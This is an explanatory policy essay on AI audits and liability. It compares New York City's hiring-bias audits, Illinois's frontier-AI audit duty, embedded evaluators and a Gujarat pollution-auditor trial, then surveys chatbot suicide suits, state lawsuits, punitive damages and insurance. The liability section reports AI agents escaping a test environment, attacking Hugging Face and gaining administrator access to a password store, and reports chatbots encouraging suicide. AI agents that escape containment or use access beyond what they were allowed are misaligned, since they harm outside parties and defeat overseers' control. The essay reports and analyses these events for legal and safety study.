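A useful audit needs a standard to compare the system with, access to the evidence, an auditor independent of the company, and a consequence when the result is bad. Financial audits have all four. An accountant checks the books against published rules, can ask for bank statements, may not own shares in the client, and can refuse to approve the accounts, which alarms investors and regulators. AI audits are much newer. New York City, whose law addresses a present harm, was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Illinois, whose law addresses catastrophic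 risk, is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers.

### How New York City measures bias

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

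The auditor calculates how often people of each sex and race advance, and compares each group with the most successful one:

selection rate = people who advance ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 54 of 150 women, the selection rates are 0.40 for men and 0.36 for women. The impact ratio for women is 0.36 ÷ 0.40, or 0.90. If the tool advanced only 45 women, their selection rate would be 0.30 and their impact ratio 0.75. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

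US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city's legislators hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios.

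### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits the way a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

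The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, has no tool that the law covers, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find.

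Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit that shows bias. The fine for one continuing violation could reach about $547,500 a year, but publishing the audit could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may explain why only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8, even though auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold.

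Some employers avoided the law by giving up AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Their applicants escape any bias in the tools but are again judged by managers, whose decisions nobody has to audit. Nobody has measured whether the tools or the managers are worse for applicants.

### What the published audits leave out

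Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because an audit can contain many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count it in the 53 per cent.

The larger problem is missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 54 out of 200, or 0.27, and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to about 0.68. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the rate for women would be 104 out of 200, or 0.52. Women would then have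 the higher rate, and the impact ratio for men would be 0.40 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.77. The published figure of 0.90 is consistent with serious discrimination against either women or men.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70 per cent of the ratios could actually have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed the missing applicants were split across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an audit meant to reveal bias.

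Some audits were of little use for other reasons. An auditor without enough real results may use test data, and at least one used randomly generated applicant scores. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools results from many companies, even if few or none of those results are their own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur (2024), notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially hard because most employers lease their tools, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's model or training data.

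### A city agency that found one problem

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also arranged for the city's technology office to help assess tools, but did not ask for that help when judging possible violations.

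Better call routing would not have solved much, because a rejected applicant cannot see that software rejected women more often than men and so would not know to complain. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that violations often come to light only through structured reviews. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may now become tougher. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their hiring tools because the department had a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. But even perfect enforcement would only ensure that audits are done and published, because the law lets employers keep using a biased tool.

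### What Illinois will audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. The act takes effect in January 2027, but its audit duty starts a year later. The audit duty applies to the same large frontier developers that California can fine. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty.

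Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the security of model weights, the response to incidents and the risks of using the model inside the company. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and with several related duties. These duties include publishing a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model and regularly sending the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

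The act does not say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one developer promises to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and to have an executive review the result. Another promises not to release a model that gives any such help. The first developer could release a dangerous model and still pass its audit if it ran the test and the executive reviewed the result. The second would fail its audit if it released the same model. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, though their frameworks are public and a very weak one might embarrass them.

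The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework, and recommend improvements where the company has fallen short. This assessment may prove more useful than the verdict on compliance, because a company with all its paperwork in order can still have a serious weakness, such as a safety team that cannot delay a release.

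Unlike checking a company's models, checking its conduct does not require understanding how the models work. An auditor can establish whether a required test took place before the release date, or whether managers overruled the person responsible for safety. This would still be possible if, as Kokotajlo worried, people stopped understanding advanced AI and came to depend on AI-written explanations. However, such an audit cannot establish whether the test would have revealed a dangerous model.

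### Who performs the audit and who sees it

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the auditor still has an interest in being hired again the next year. Only a handful of companies will need these audits, so an auditor that loses one client could lose much of its business.

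The act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions make sense for information that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it.

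Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each type of redaction. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they request the report, the act again gives them access "with redactions". A separate clause keeps any unredacted report held by the state out of public records, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not clearly entitle officials to them. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue a developer using a report that the developer has redacted.

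In Illinois, a bad audit can lead to a penalty, unlike a bad impact ratio in New York. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. These amounts are small for companies of this size, and a damaging report may cost them more in lost customers.

Illinois's audit requirement provides a verifier, which California's law mostly lacks. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and assessments. However, the company hires the Illinois verifier, which mainly checks whether the company kept its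 own promises.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have already given outsiders closer access than Illinois will require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

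OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and writes its own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Someone who works inside a company for months can learn things that an annual visitor would miss, such as how managers react when a test result threatens a launch date. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. Companies also enter these arrangements voluntarily, so they could narrow them after an unwelcome report.

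| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Standard | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Employer | Impact ratios, with no minimum | Employer posts a summary |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Mainly the developer's own framework | Developer publishes the report and can redact it |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | None set by law | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
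| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | A scope agreed with OpenAI | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

In all four cases, the company under examination chooses its examiner.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in India tested how much that matters. In the state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As in Illinois, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories but not others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

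The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The heaviest polluters accounted for much of the fall.

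This is much stronger evidence than any study of AI audits has produced. The researchers assigned factories at random, checked the auditors' reports against separate measurements, and found a change in the harm itself. But they introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show whether central payment, random assignment, repeat checks or bonuses caused most of the change. Gujarat's auditors also measured known pollutants against legal limits that the regulator could enforce.

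New York City could copy the scheme fairly directly by assigning auditors from an approved list, collecting the fees itself and having a second auditor recalculate a sample of the ratios. Since the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems where the city had found one, even a small number of repeat checks would probably catch many more. The city would also need to set a minimum ratio, or require employers to fix or justify tools with low ratios, because the factories in Gujarat cleaned up in response to limits that already existed.

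Illinois would find this harder because two competent auditors might disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority, and neither would have a test to settle it. Changing who pays would still be simple. The act already requires large developers to cover the state's costs of administering it, and legislators could use the same fees to pay auditors whom the state selects. Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few people are qualified. The list of contributors to *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer works at Transluce, which now assesses OpenAI.

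### Could one auditor cover both risks?

An auditor under New York City's law needs to know statistics and employment law and have records of applicants' race and sex, while an auditor under Illinois's law needs to understand computer security, dangerous capabilities and how a large company makes decisions. Hiring records are private, but leaking them would not help anyone build a weapon, whereas leaking a developer's account of how its safeguards fail might. It would make little sense to give a hiring auditor access to such an account, or to expect a bioweapons expert to notice that an employer had pooled its data misleadingly.

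The market has so far divided in the same way. The auditors that Gerchick and colleagues found most often were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI turned to organisations that study frontier models. A large firm could employ both kinds of specialist, as accounting firms employ both tax and fraud specialists, but it would still be doing two audits against two standards.

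Supervision of auditors is easier to share between hiring and frontier AI. Both kinds of auditor can lose business by being candid, and both can be careless without anyone noticing. One public body could license them, investigate conflicts of interest, repeat a sample of their work and keep a permanent public archive of their reports. Arnold and Toner's proposal for public supervision of auditors would fit this role. The archive would have saved Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours, and it would stop employers from replacing last year's audit with a more flattering one at the same web address.

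In a few cases, a single audit would help with both risks. If a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations, the same failure may endanger a suicidal teenager and help a would-be poisoner. An auditor who checked how the company tests and repairs its safeguards would be examining a cause of both dangers. Illinois's act does not require this, since it defines catastrophic risk almost as narrowly as California's does. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who praised the law when Pritzker signed it, mentioned fraud and election interference among the dangers of AI, but the audit would not cover ordinary cases of either.

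### When an audit misleads

Critics of auditing argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because people trust it. New York offers some evidence for this. One auditor that Gerchick and colleagues studied declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. A software supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. An employer who reads this may stop looking for discrimination, and may cite the audit in its defence if an applicant sues. Gujarat's regulator had the same problem on a larger scale, with files full of readings just under the limit.

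A defender of audits can answer that companies praise their own products anyway, and that an audit at least gives outsiders something to check. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of New York's audits because the law had forced employers to publish numbers, including the ratios below 0.8 and the count of missing applicants.

This answer works well when auditors publish their data and poorly when they publish only a judgement. A reader of an Illinois report may learn that the company substantially complied but find the auditor's reasons redacted. The act helps by requiring the report to describe its methods and the information the auditor reviewed. It would help more if auditors also had to list what they had not examined, such as whether the company's thresholds were low enough to prevent a disaster. The false assurance comes mostly from readers mistaking a narrow finding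 for a broad one. Stating the audit's scope plainly on the first page would prevent some of that and take almost no extra work.

### Scoring audits

The two laws address different causes of harm. New York's auditors check hiring software for skewed selection, while Illinois's will check whether companies neglect their own safety plans. A careless company might have both problems, but fixing one will not fix the other.

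The laws' triggers overlap even less. An employer's small résumé screener uses far fewer operations than Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶, and New York City's law covers a frontier developer only as an employer that screens its own applicants.

Nobody has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where audits reduced harm only after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and neither AI law has adopted those changes.

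The main harm from audits is false assurance, which falls on the people they are meant to protect. Audits also cost money, though Illinois spares smaller developers this expense. If one agency had to supervise both hiring audits and frontier audits, the two could also compete for the same few experts.

A rule against discriminatory AI probably does more to reduce biased hiring than an audit requirement. Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. Audits would still help prove a violation. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires no audit but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers therefore have a reason to test their tools, whereas New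 York's law encourages them to hide the results. For catastrophic risk, audits have no obvious substitute, because without them outsiders cannot find out whether a developer follows its safety plan.

Local Law 144 scores +1 for present harm and 0 for catastrophic risk. The +1 is generous and rests on the published ratios that researchers and applicants' lawyers can use. Illinois's audit duty scores 0 for present harm and a provisional +1 for catastrophic risk until the first reports appear in 2028. Audits as a measure therefore score +1 for both, but a legislature has to pass two laws to address both kinds of harm.

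## Liability: from chatbot deaths to uninsurable disasters

In Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty after a bad audit. Liability law lets people harmed by an AI system sue the company themselves, even if no legislator foresaw how the system would fail. Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent harm.

### How the prospect of paying prevents harm

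Suppose a chatbot company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident for which a court would award $100 million. Its expected liability is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million a year. A better safeguard would cost $2 million a year and lower the chance to 1 per cent, and so the expected liability to $1 million. The company would therefore spend $2 million a year to reduce its expected liability by $4 million, and fewer people would get hurt.

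There is some evidence that people respond to liability in this way. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that limiting drivers' liability for accidents increased road deaths in the US states that did so.

When a company has to pay depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as an inequality. A defendant is careless if it omitted a precaution whose burden (B) was smaller than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

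B < P × L

In the example, the safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $4 million in expected losses, so a company that went without it would be negligent.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts mostly reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under product liability law in most US states, the victim of a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. But many design claims resemble negligence claims, since the victim often has to show that a safer design was feasible.

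The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for new technology. Jurors will struggle to say what reasonable care means in training a frontier model, and a company that did what its rivals do has a fairly good defence against a negligence claim. Strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care and also rewards a company for finding precautions that no court would have thought to require.

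### Deaths after chatbot conversations

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges both negligence and strict product liability, so the negligence claims could still go ahead if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

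A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes. The lawyers' motion discussed eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by December.

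One newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about philosophy, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chatbot had convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

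OpenAI denies that it caused these deaths. In the Raine case, it told the court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT was to blame (Kang 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Causation is hard to prove because a suicide usually has several causes and a jury has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. But the families have transcripts of what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than a rejected job applicant usually has.

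OpenAI also argues that product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The families reply that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and that this design is a defect.

Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, used the same argument in an earlier Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. It also argued that the First Amendment covers chatbots as it covers songs and films blamed for suicides, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 the federal judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant,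 Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling that binds other courts.

AI companies can also try to invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies.

Several suits concern violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

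That defence looks weaker in the suits over a mass school shooting in British Columbia. According to the complaints that Edelson PC describes, OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the shooter's account. They closed the account, and the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly. The province has also sued, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

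These cases come closest to linking chatbot harms with catastrophic risk. If courts decide that a company must act when its staff see a user planning a shooting, the company will also have a reason to watch for users planning a chemical attack. But closer monitoring would leave ordinary users with less privacy.

### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls that month. In October it reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations, including those about suicide, by 65 to 80 per cent.

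The lawsuit probably contributed, but California's legislature was passing its companion chatbot law at the same time, and Adam's death had received wide publicity. OpenAI also measured the improvement against its own standards. The conversations at issue in the Habib case took place after these changes. If the family's account is right, the new safeguards failed in the kind of case they were meant for. Parental controls also do little when parents see no danger, and Mathias's father said the family had not been worried.

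A court can sometimes impose a precaution directly. In one case, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

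### Florida and eight more states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It seeks damages, changes to the company's conduct and up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable, so that he could not rely on the company to pay the whole cost.

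On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data, and conversations that encouraged suicide, violence and delusions. They also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

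A state that can show OpenAI misled parents about the risk doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. But as with Illinois's audits, a company can comply by promising less. If OpenAI only stopped calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers, parents would be better informed, but the chatbot would be no safer. The negligence and product claims are more useful for changing the product.

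### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July breach, in which its agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. SB 53's reporting duty had not covered the breach, so the suit relies on much older and broader laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither law requires a death or $1 billion in damage.

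Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively but deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting and tested the models in an environment they could escape from. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores the company's passwords and keys, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

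OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It may be unfair to sue one company for a problem they all have, but common practice is not a complete defence even under negligence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be careless.

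| Suit | Harm at issue | Main legal grounds | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Harm to users, especially children | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Mainly harm to users, with some claims about agents | Misleading claims of safety | Depends on the state |
| California, November 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents | Unfair competition, public nuisance | $2,500 |

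The size of any fine in California depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fine would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, the fine would total $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices.

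A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could do more for safety than a fine. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had already promised more isolated test environments, restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. An order could make those promises binding even when they slow OpenAI's work.

Courts have split in earlier public nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had to help pay for removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly stresses what OpenAI knew. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI can argue that California is also applying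 the law too broadly, particularly as the breach did little lasting damage.

If California wins, a state will be able to act on a warning sign before a catastrophe, without new legislation. Private plaintiffs will find this harder because American courts usually require them to show a past or imminent injury of their own. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers doubt anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster in advance. A nonprofit has nevertheless filed its own suit over the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

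### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

Liability deters a company less when an accident could cost more than the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full what a court might order.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million. But a company worth $100 billion can pay no more than that in court, so its expected liability is only $100 billion ÷ 10,000, or $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society $50 million overall, but the company would lose $40 million by buying it.

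| Value of the company | Most it can pay | Expected payment | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 million | 1% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 million | 100% |

The last row is too optimistic. Most of an AI company's market value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster that killed many people would probably wipe those out before a court could collect anything. In the worst cases, there would be no court or plaintiffs left.

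Shavell also showed that strict liability can work less well than negligence for a company in this position. Suppose a $7 million precaution would halve the risk. Under strict liability, it would reduce the company's expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, if courts regarded the precaution as reasonable care, a company that bought it would owe nothing after an accident, so it would spend $7 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million. But this works only if courts know what to require, and no standard of care has yet been established for frontier models.

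### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, he would have them make defendants pay for the risk of one through punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same kind of failure. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation. American courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. He would also make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some of the harm it causes.

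In the example above, liability leaves $90 million of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose that the fault behind the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident that the company survives. To make the company expect to pay the missing $90 million, the court would have to set punitive damages so that:

punitive damages × 1/100 = $90 million

That gives $9 billion, which the company could pay. It would then have a reason to spend up to the full $100 million on preventing the catastrophe, plus the cost of the smaller accident.

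But $9 billion is 900 times the compensation, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million and would add only $900,000 to the company's expected cost. A plaintiff could reply that the Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well as actual harm. But a judge would still have to be willing to base an enormous award on a catastrophe that did not occur.

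The calculation also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If the true chance were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the uncovered harm would be $900,000 and the right award $90 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of 100, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Weil could fairly answer that current practice implicitly sets the uncovered risk at zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

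His method works best when the smaller accident and the catastrophe share a cause. The Hugging Face breach is a good candidate, because poor containment could also let a more dangerous model escape. A suicide after chatbot conversations is a weaker candidate unless the fault was a general failure of the model's safeguards. California's suit seeks civil penalties and court-ordered changes, so it will not directly test Weil's idea.

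### Compulsory insurance and its limits

Lawmakers could also respond to Shavell's problem by requiring insurance. Suppose the law made the $100 billion company insure itself for a further $400 billion. The insurer would charge at least $400 billion ÷ 10,000, or $40 million. Together with the $10 million the company expects to pay from its own assets, this would cover half of the expected harm. An insurer that inspected the company could also charge less for good safeguards or refuse to cover a reckless release.

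This depends on whether the insurer can judge the company's precautions. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and insurance may even make companies less careful. Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance raised road deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. Car insurers can use records of millions of accidents to set prices, but there are no such records for an AI catastrophe.

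Private insurers may also be unable to provide so much cover. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster they have paid for, cost them about $100 billion in today's money. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and settled for partial cover. Each reactor site must carry $500 million in private insurance, and the operators share a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion, where the law caps their liability. This guarantees victims some money, but the cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, so an AI scheme that copied it would leave much of Shavell's problem unsolved.

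Many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. Insurers can absorb one large accident more easily than thousands of simultaneous claims, and if many businesses rely on the same model, a single fault could affect them all.

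The exclusions also affect present harms. A hospital or shop whose insurance policy excludes AI has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But if a small business can't afford the damages, its victims may get nothing.

### Proof and innovation

Even a company with plenty of money pays only if someone can prove a case. The developer holds the training records and internal test results, and its lawyers will resist handing them over. After a large disaster, the evidence might point to several companies. If a criminal uses an altered open-weight model to attack a hospital, the original developer can blame the criminal, whoever altered the model, and the hospital's poor security. Courts divide responsibility in complicated cases, but this takes years. A developer that thinks it will probably escape payment has less reason to spend on safety.

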